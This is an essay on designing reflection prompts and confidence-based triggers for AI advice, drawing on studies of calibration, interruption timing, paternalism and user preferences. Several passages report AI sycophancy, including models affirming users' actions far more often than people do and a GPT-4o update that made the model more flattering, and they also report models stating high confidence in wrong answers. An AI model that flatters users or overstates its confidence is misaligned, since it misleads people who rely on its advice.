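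A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model's average stated confidence on factual questions was 98.8 out of 100, but its confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing (AUROC 0.47). In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported an average confidence of about 98 on a chart-reading quiz, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%.

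Some models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they could have expected from guessing at random and stating a 25% probability for each guess.

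A model's confidence is somewhat informative even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. On the 87 problems it attempted, its estimates predicted which ones it would settle with an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. Leaving out the problems it gave less than an even chance probably made the rest harder to rank.

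A trigger that flags the most doubtful tenth of answers works if the model's confidence ranks answers correctly, but the rule that weighs doubt against stakes also requires accurate probabilities. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found models whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but was badly calibrated.

A question's difficulty can also help designers decide when to show a reflection prompt. Sánchez gave six companies' leading models financial questions to answer from a folder of mostly irrelevant documents. The models were right 92% to 100% of the time when a question required linking two facts, but only 38% to 71% when it required linking five. A designer who can estimate how many facts a question requires linking could reserve prompts for those that require many.

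### Asking a second model

A model that makes the same mistake every time will look confident. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, but repeating a question still can't expose an error the model makes consistently.

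A second model may not make the same error. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how improbable the first model's answer was under a second model. On a broad general-knowledge exam, this measure predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.73, versus 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The traffic-light trial with doctors also used several models, but it averaged their confidence.

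*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) provides evidence closer to real advice. An expert reviewed 100 claims that had already passed an automatic check, without knowing how a second AI judge had rated them. Of the claims the judge disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others. The errors were small but could matter to a patient. For example, one claim gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

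The paper suggests that combining judges could catch most of the remaining errors, because the second judge had rejected three of the five errors the expert found. That is probably too optimistic, because the expert's sample contained a disproportionate number of disputed claims. By a rough calculation from the published rates, the second judge disputed about 4% of all accepted claims, and these contained about a third of the errors. Judging from the percentages, the expert saw only 11 disputed claims, so the true share of errors could be quite different.

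Models can also give the same wrong answer. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) compared three models that graded students' answers. The models disagreed in 155 cases, but all three made the same error in another 89. A trigger based on disagreement would miss those 89.

The next table applies these results to the 1,000 answers in the example, 50 of which are wrong.

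| Trigger | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Errors prevented | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example's trigger | 40 | 95 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Second model's surprise, exam questions | 17 | 95 | 5 | 3.7% |
| First model's own uncertainty, exam questions | 8 | 95 | 2.5 | 4.6% |
| Second judge, cardiology claims | 16 | 26 | 5 | 3.6% |

*Rough estimates. The two middle rows assume bell-shaped scores and a threshold that flags 10% of right answers. All rows assume that a prompt prevents 30% of the errors it accompanies.*

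The rows come from different models and tasks, so they aren't a ranking of the methods. But they suggest that designers can't yet count on a trigger to catch 80% of errors.

### When users take silence as approval

If some answers are flagged, users may assume the rest are safe. With the example's trigger, this would be partly reasonable, because the error rate among unflagged answers falls from 5% to 1.2%. With the second model's surprise as the trigger, it falls only to 3.7%, so the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that an answer is correct.

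False reassurance can cancel the benefit of a weak trigger. Using the second model's surprise as the trigger prevents 5 errors but leaves 33 wrong answers unflagged. If users become 15 percentage points less likely to reject an unflagged wrong answer, they accept about 5 more, which cancels the gain. The example's trigger is much safer because it prevents 12 errors and leaves 10 wrong answers unflagged.

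People do seem to read signs of confidence this way. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". In their experiment, 5,151 people each judged a screenshot of one chatbot answer. Signs of high confidence raised perceived accuracy to 3.77 out of 5, from 3.62 with signs of low confidence, and the effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The effect is small, and the comparison doesn't show how people interpret an answer with no label. But the result is consistent with the chatbot study in which one participant felt more comfortable trusting replies that the browser extension had not flagged.

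An AI that sometimes declines to answer can also make its remaining advice more persuasive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions. One group got advice on all eight. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions it displayed "No advice available." The researchers had chosen those two at random, so the missing advice was unrelated to the quality of the rest.

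On the last two decisions, both groups got the same kind of advice. Among people who rated their financial skills highly, 53% of those with the selective AI switched to its recommendation, compared with 38% of those whose AI always gave advice. Everyone else accepted the advice slightly less often with the selective AI (68% against 73%), but that difference could be due to chance.

All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm here. If a faulty trigger had chosen when to give advice, the same confidence would have been misplaced. However, the group that always got advice also got two recommendations to switch options even if their own choice was already good. These may have annoyed the confident participants and made them less receptive later, which would explain part of the gap.

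A company can estimate how many errors its trigger misses by having experts check a random sample of unflagged answers, as the cardiology study did for claims that had passed its check. It could then tell users that, for example, the flags catch about a third of errors. Users may ignore that message too, but the company would at least know whether the absence of a flag is a reason to trust an answer.

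### Learning which help to offer

A trigger determines only whether a prompt appears. An interface could also choose among several kinds of help to suit the question and the person. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) tested a way to learn which kind to offer from records of earlier decisions, which avoids experimenting on people who depend on the system.

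Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, such as someone with osteoporosis who wanted to become more flexible. For each decision, the system could give no help, an explanation alone, an explanation with a recommendation, or a button to request both. The researchers first assigned these options at random to 142 people. They sorted the decisions into 64 situations, defined by the concept at issue, the person's knowledge and need for cognition, and whether the AI was right. When the goal was accuracy, the method in effect picked the kind of help that had produced the most right answers in each situation.

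The resulting policy beat a fixed display of recommendations and explanations in experiments with 316 and 964 people. In the first experiment, participants high in need for cognition got 75% right with the policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone.

The policy worked mainly by withholding help when the AI was wrong, which it could do because the researchers had specified which answers were wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Their result is best read as an estimate of what a perfect trigger could achieve, though people could still have scored higher. They would have scored about 88% if they had accepted all the right advice and done as well as usual on the remaining questions.

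The experiments give little support to tailoring prompts to personality. When the goal was accuracy, the best choices did not differ significantly between people high and low in need for cognition. The first group did use the button to ask for help more often, 52% of the time compared with 21%. A button can therefore reduce overreliance simply because many people never press it.

The results also suggest that a lack of thought is not the only cause of overreliance, since an explanation can engage people and still mislead them. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more when the AI gave explanations without recommendations than when it gave both, but they also followed its mistakes more often.

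### Choosing the moment

A prompt is easier to ignore when it interrupts something. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, asked 24 people in a brain scanner to accept or reject software based on the permissions it requested. Participants responded wrongly to 22.9% of the warnings that appeared while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory, compared with 8.8% of those that appeared after they had recalled it. The second rate was about the same as when they had no code to remember (7.4%).

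The researchers then worked with Google's Chrome team on an online experiment with 856 people. Participants watched a short video, described it and copied a code to another site. At one of nine moments, a message offered to remove unwanted software from their browser.

| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While a page was loading | 22% |
| While the site was processing the video | 24% |
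| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page opened | 45% |
| On moving to another website | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the window | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the code | 87% |

Clicking "Dismiss" counted as a response, so these figures measure whether people dealt with the message, not whether they followed its advice. At the better moments, people also moved the mouse more slowly and less directly toward a button, which suggests that they thought about the message more.

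While a chatbot prepares an answer, it could ask the user a question such as "Do you think this combination is safe?" This would add little time and let her decide before she sees the advice. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment was a similar pause, but it gave people nothing to do. A coding agent's permission request, by contrast, may arrive after the programmer has moved on to other work. The agent could hold requests that aren't urgent until she returns.

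### When the AI is better than the user

Rejecting wrong advice helps only if the user then finds the right answer. In the first example, showing the prompt on every answer stopped users from accepting wrong advice in 15 of every 1,000 cases and led them to reject right advice in 9.5. The prompt therefore adds correct decisions only if users find the right answer more than 63% of the time after rejecting a wrong one. In the cognitive surrender experiments, participants did so about 74% of the time overall but only 31% under a 30-second limit. The prompt would add one or two correct decisions per 1,000 at the overall rate and remove about five at the time-limited rate.

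A reflection prompt can do more harm when the AI is much more accurate than the user. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the user alone would be right 75% of the time. If the prompt leads her to replace 100 of the AI's answers with her own, and she chooses which ones no better than at random, she will make about 20 fewer correct decisions. This may be why, in the trial with GPT-4, doctors who saw the AI's answer first made better final diagnoses than those who gave their own answer first.

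Confident people may be especially likely to reject good advice. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, when the AI gave advice on every decision, people who considered themselves skilled rejected 62% of its final recommendations, even though all of them were sound. Some were right to keep their choice, because each question had two good options. All participants chose an option before the AI responded, so the experiment can't show whether choosing first made them more likely to reject advice.

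The exercise experiments showed that people with weaker judgment than an AI can still improve on its answers if something directs them to the cases where it is wrong. With the example's trigger, the prompt prevents 12 errors and causes about one wrong rejection, so to break even, users would need to find the right answer in only 8% of the cases where they reject a wrong one. Without such a trigger, asking patients to second-guess a system with far more medical knowledge than they have is likely to make their decisions worse.

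It makes more sense to ask the user what they haven't told the chatbot, because they can answer that without judging whether a drug is safe, and the chatbot can use their reply to correct its answer.

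## Is it paternalistic to make users reflect?

Suppose the man on a blood thinner asks a chatbot about ibuprofen and has to wait 20 seconds and answer a question before he sees the reply. The designer added this step for his sake, but he didn't ask for it. That fits the usual meaning of paternalism, which is interfering with a person's choice for their own good without their consent. Whether it is wrong depends largely on how hard the step is to get past and on who would suffer from a bad decision.

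### Nudges that leave the choice open

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler wrote the best-known defense of mild paternalism. Their 2003 paper, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, defines a policy as paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. By that broad definition, even a line of small print is paternalistic if it warns users for their own good. Sunstein and Thaler want the word to describe a policy without condemning it.

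They mainly argue that somebody has to design the setting in which people choose, and that the design will influence them. They imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers better off, at random, to make them as fat as possible, or to match what they would choose on their own. She may be unable to do the last, which sounds the most respectful, because if the order of the food shapes what customers want, they may have no prior preference for her to follow. In that case, she might as well try to make them better off by putting the fruit first, while leaving the desserts available.

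A chatbot's designer also has to present things in some order, and even an interface that answers immediately influences people, as the skin lesion experiment showed. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify every prompt, because a designer can choose not to add a 20-second wait. Sunstein and Thaler accept that some measures go beyond unavoidable influence, and they defend these separately.

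That defense depends on people being in situations where they are likely to choose badly. For example, American rules give people who buy from a door-to-door seller three days to cancel. One can support this rule without assuming that the purchase was a mistake. Sunstein and Thaler think such cooling-off periods make most sense when people rarely face the decision and emotions are likely to run high. Those conditions would support a pause before advice about ending a marriage, but not before each of the 40 questions a pharmacist asks in a day, which are neither rare nor likely to be emotional.

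Sunstein and Thaler also admit that preserving a choice and blocking it differ only in degree, because people can get past most barriers with some effort or expense. Reflection prompts also vary in how hard they are to get past.

| Reflection prompt | What it costs the user to get past it | Closest category in Sunstein and Thaler |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer or accuracy prompt | Nothing | Disclosure of information |
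| Answer hidden behind a button | One click | Minimal paternalism, which sets a default |
| Deciding first | An answer, even a careless one | Coerced choice |
| Delay | The wait | Procedural constraint, such as a cooling-off period |
| Block until someone else approves | A phone call, and perhaps a harmful delay | Close to removing the choice |

Sunstein and Thaler point out that making people choose can be paternalistic, even though it favors no particular answer, because it overrides those who would rather not choose. A tired patient who wants a clear recommendation from a system that knows more than she does isn't obviously making a mistake. If the system is much more accurate than she is, prompting her to reflect may also leave her worse off, in which case Sunstein and Thaler's defense of paternalism fails.

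### Does a prompt engage judgment or bypass it?

Some philosophers object even to nudges that work. In *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, Collins quotes Hausman and Welch, who argue that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if people would have chosen just as badly without it. They distinguish persuading people through facts and valid arguments from exploiting their inattention or fear of losses. They concede that persuasion may never be purely rational, since a warm smile can make an argument more convincing, but they think the difference in aim still matters.

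The paternalism objection is strongest against defaults such as automatic enrollment in a pension, which work because most people do nothing. Reflection prompts are meant to make people think, but some of them also work through inertia. For example, hiding the answer behind a button can reduce overreliance simply because many people never press it. By contrast, asking the man which of his medicines could interact with ibuprofen gives him a reason to think about the blood thinner.

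An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that critics and defenders of nudges share a mistaken view of the mind, and that nudging need not be manipulative. Even if that is right, a design that depends on people doing nothing is poorly suited to making them reflect.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) propose an alternative called a boost, which aims to improve people's ability to make their own choices instead of steering their behavior. In one of their examples, doctors, patients and others reason better about medical test results when they see counts of people instead of probabilities. Showing counts is a short-term boost, because it helps only with the problem at hand. Teaching people to convert probabilities into counts themselves is a long-term boost, and participants in one study still had the skill 15 weeks later. A long-term boost for AI users might teach them to write down their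 own view before they ask the AI.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff think boosts respect autonomy more than nudges do, because a boost works only if people understand what it is for and choose to cooperate. Reminders and warnings fall in between, since they overlap with short-term boosts but also count as "educative nudges" in Sunstein's later work. Most reflection prompts belong in this middle group. However, a prompt that the man can't skip doesn't respect his autonomy as a boost would, because he can't decline it, even though it may exercise his judgment.

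Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also suggest removing the intervention to test whether the new behavior lasts. If it does, the intervention was probably a boost. Few experiments on reflection prompts have tried this. The messages about how people used a chatbot to practice fractions come closest to passing, because people who had seen them did better on a later test without AI. Lasting effects don't show that an intervention is acceptable, though, because a compulsory course can also teach people something that lasts for years.

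Disrespect can also make a prompt less effective. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of how chatbots give feedback, discusses psychological reactance, a motivational response people have when they feel that their freedom of choice is threatened. According to the study, advice to eat more healthily may strengthen a person's wish to stick with their original choice. If the man feels that the chatbot is lecturing him, he may become more determined to take the ibuprofen. So even a designer who cares only about results has a reason to make prompts polite and easy to dismiss.

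### When someone else bears the harm

Prompting the man is the clearest case of paternalism, because he himself would suffer the bleeding. Sunstein and Thaler cite the political ethicist Dennis Thompson's three criteria for justified paternalism: the person's judgment is impaired, the intervention is temporary and reversible, and it prevents a serious and irreversible harm. A brief question about his other medicines easily meets the last two. The first is doubtful, because his judgment may be good and he may just not know that the drugs interact.

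When a user lacks knowledge, the best response is to supply it. The chatbot can ask what else he takes, as a pharmacist would, and then explain the risk. If he replies that he has discussed the risk with his doctor and wants to take one tablet anyway, further obstacles would override a decision he has already thought about.

Suppose a doctor is about to prescribe ibuprofen to a patient on an AI's advice. A prompt that makes her stop is meant to protect the patient, so it isn't paternalistic toward her. Sunstein and Thaler call steering people's choices to help vulnerable third parties "libertarian benevolence." The doctor can still object that the prompt wastes time or delays urgent treatment, as a warfarin alert in Philadelphia did for four patients. Those are good reasons to change or remove the prompt, but she can't claim a personal right to take risks with someone else's health. The charge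 of paternalism applies only if the hospital's aim is to protect the doctor, for example from a lawsuit.

A lawyer has even less reason to complain, because she already owes her client and the court a duty to check what she files. But checking costs money, and the client usually pays. A client who wants a cheap first draft of a contract, and understands that it may contain errors, can reasonably accept that risk. A rule that made the lawyer verify every line anyway would be paternalistic toward the client. The client can't accept the same risk for a court filing, because citing an invented case also wastes the time of the judge and the other side.

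A chatbot often can't tell who would be harmed. "How much acetaminophen is safe?" could come from an adult with a headache or from the parent of a feverish toddler. Asking who the medicine is for would settle this, and the chatbot needs to know that anyway to give the right dose.

### What people say they want, and what they choose

People generally say they want an AI to correct them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, a 2025 study with over 2,000 participants, 77.4% agreed that AI systems should offer alternative viewpoints or corrections when users discuss something inaccurate. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Such statements are easy to agree with, because few people would say they prefer to remain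 wrong.

People may also be thinking of someone else when they support protection. The Collective Intelligence Project asked what a company should do if a chatbot conversation revealed a mental health crisis. If a friend was in crisis, 30.1% wanted a human to review the conversation and reach out. If the crisis was their own, people preferred less intrusive options. The most popular was a hotline referral (38.9%), and 12.9% thought the company should do nothing. A survey that finds support for prompting "users" may therefore overstate how many people want prompts themselves.

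When people try different chatbots, many choose one that agrees with them. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic AI (one that excessively agrees with and validates the user), a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI as the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found a similar preference in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people.

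*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog article (Lee, 2026), describes a 2026 experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. Those whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the validating one.

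This is decent evidence that a challenge can make people think more and enjoy the conversation less. As Lee points out, it doesn't show that they made better decisions. The experiment also covered only one conversation on one kind of problem, and people might come to value a challenging chatbot after using it for months.

Other research suggests that people don't always like how much they rely on AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied people who ask AI to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner. It analyzed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude since December 2022. Each participant then saw a report on their own use, which compared requests that amounted to "tell me what to think or do" with requests for help in working something out.

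Only 12 of the 52 participants had correctly named the role they most often gave the AI, such as making a decision or interpreting someone's behavior. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" After seeing the report, 19 said they intended to rely less on the AI in this way.

The group as a whole was less unhappy than these reactions suggest. Although 23 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said their use was about right and 4 wanted to use it more. For personal questions, 24 wanted AI to balance direction and support for their own judgment equally, 22 leaned toward help reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned toward being told what to do. The labels in the report may also have influenced participants, since "tell me what to think" sounds unflattering. Cheng and colleagues did not follow up to see whether anyone changed their habits.

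Neither study shows what people would consent to. Hall and Hart measured how much people enjoyed a conversation, but someone can enjoy an agreeable chatbot in casual conversation and still welcome an interruption before mixing two drugs. Cheng and colleagues recorded regret, but people can regret a choice without agreeing to let someone else restrict it.

To consent to a prompt, people would need to know what it does and what its drawbacks are. Nobody in either study considered an offer such as "This will interrupt you twice a week for 20 seconds, and about seven times in ten it will be unnecessary." And if preferences depend on how a choice is presented, as Sunstein and Thaler argue, a pleasant conversation and an unflattering report will bring out different preferences, and it isn't obvious which should count.

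A better study would describe a prompt accurately, let people turn it on in advance, and count how many still had it on months later. Sunstein and Thaler describe a savings plan that worked this way. Employees agreed to save more each time they got a raise, and they could leave at any time. At the first company to try it, those who joined went from saving 3.5% of their pay to 11.6% in a little over two years, and very few left. Some may have stayed out of inertia, but that would be less of a worry with a reflection prompt, because people would notice it each time it interrupted them.

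### Who should decide to add the pause

The user, an employer, the AI company or a regulator could each decide that a prompt should appear. They have different reasons to care about errors and about the user's time.

| Who adds the prompt | Why they might want it | What might lead them astray |
|---|---|---|
| User | Avoids harm to himself | Impatience, and not knowing when he needs it |
| Employer | Avoids costly mistakes and lawsuits | Can use the prompt to shift blame to staff |
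| AI company | Protects its reputation | Users may prefer a faster, more agreeable rival |
| Regulator | Prevents public harm | Doesn't pay for the time that prompts take |

When a user's mistake would harm other people, the user's employer is often in the best position to decide whether to require a reflection prompt. A hospital pays for its doctors' time and for many of their mistakes, so it has a reason to keep a prompt that works and drop one that doesn't. Its staff also agreed to follow its procedures when they took the job. But a hospital could keep a useless prompt because a doctor who clicked "I have checked this" is easier to blame.

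AI companies have weaker incentives to interrupt people. Cheng et al. (2026) reported in *Science* that, when asked for personal advice, AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and more eager to use it again.

According to Lee, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more flattering. One cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The quick reversal suggests that embarrassment can restrain a company, but it works best when the problem is obvious, and users are much less likely to notice that a pause for reflection is missing.

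Companies have also removed some of their warnings. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks that dropping medical disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and use the products more. Users may have lost little protection, since disclaimers had little effect in most experiments. But companies that remove disclaimers, which users can ignore, are unlikely to add a 20-second wait voluntarily.

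Pataranutaporn also objects to making users responsible for judging the advice. If a company does that, he told O'Donnell, "you basically free yourself of the obligation to provide the correct advice". This is also a serious objection to reflection prompts, because a company that can make its chatbot more accurate shouldn't ask users to catch the errors instead.

Some companies have promised to leave personal decisions to the user. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to end a relationship, rather than answer for them. It also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. The reminders depend on session length, not on the risk of the advice, so they would not appear during the man's two-minute question about ibuprofen.

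Personal advice can have high stakes. In a South Korean survey that Lee cites, 449 of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counseling. Among those 449 people, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, on its advice.

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that models often tell users what to do when asked personal questions. The researchers used questions that had originally received directive answers and asked each model to choose first whether the user wanted a fast answer, learning or self-discovery. The three models chose a fast answer 49% to 58% of the time. They gave fewer directive answers when told that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. A company could easily offer a setting that lets users state this preference.

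A company may have little commercial reason to make reflection the default. In one comparison, 200 people preferred directive answers to less directive ones from models that the researchers had retrained, but they chose the less directive answers when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. A company that trains its models on immediate preferences will therefore tend to get directive answers.

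Regulators could correct for this, but the European Union's AI Act does so only in part. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't prescribe a pause or a question. Its closest equivalent to a cognitive forcing function applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, where two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

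Article 14 is meant mostly to protect third parties, such as a job applicant whom a recruiter assesses with AI, so it is hardly paternalistic. For the same reason, it generally doesn't protect a man who asks a general-purpose chatbot about his own medicines.

The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

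A law requiring the same reflection prompt on every chatbot would be premature. Sunstein and Thaler, who are sympathetic to such measures, think large programs are most justified when repeated experiments have shown that they work. Experiments have not shown that any general reflection prompt for AI advice works.

### Opting in, opting out and exempting experts

Prompts that users choose to turn on raise the least concern about paternalism, but many people who need them won't turn them on. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' study mostly didn't know how they used AI. People who enjoy effortful thinking are probably the most likely to sign up, and they may already benefit more from prompts. An interface could first show people a report on their own use and then offer the prompt. Their choice would be better informed, although a report can't show them which answers were wrong.

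A prompt that is on by default would reach many more people than one they had to turn on. According to Sunstein and Thaler, over 90% of people make their organs available in countries that presume consent, compared with under 20% in the United States, where donors had to sign up. They attribute the gap mainly to the default, though countries differ in other ways too. The strength of defaults is also a reason for caution, because users leaving the prompt on is weak evidence that they agree to it.

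For decisions that affect only the user, a prompt to reflect that is on by default is easiest to defend if he can turn it off from the prompt itself. He should be able to turn it off by topic, so that he can stop needless prompts about houseplants and still get warnings about drugs. The interface could also offer to turn it back on after a few months, since he may have switched it off in a moment of irritation.

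When bad advice could harm someone else, the user shouldn't have sole control over whether reflection prompts are turned off. A doctor in a hurry has a reason to turn off a prompt that protects her patient. The hospital could make that decision instead, and let her skip the prompt in an emergency and explain later.

Experts often have the best practical case for an exemption, because they can judge the advice without help and see the prompt so often that they may stop reading it. But expertise gives limited protection against bad advice, as the mammogram experiment showed even for very experienced radiologists. It is also confined to a field, so a cardiologist who asks about her taxes is a beginner. And a chatbot usually can't verify a user's claim to be an expert.

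A hospital could base exemptions from reflection prompts on performance instead of job titles. It could occasionally plant wrong suggestions in training cases and show fewer prompts to doctors who reliably catch them. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the AI system, because a doctor who has learned to spot one model's mistakes may not recognize the next one's.
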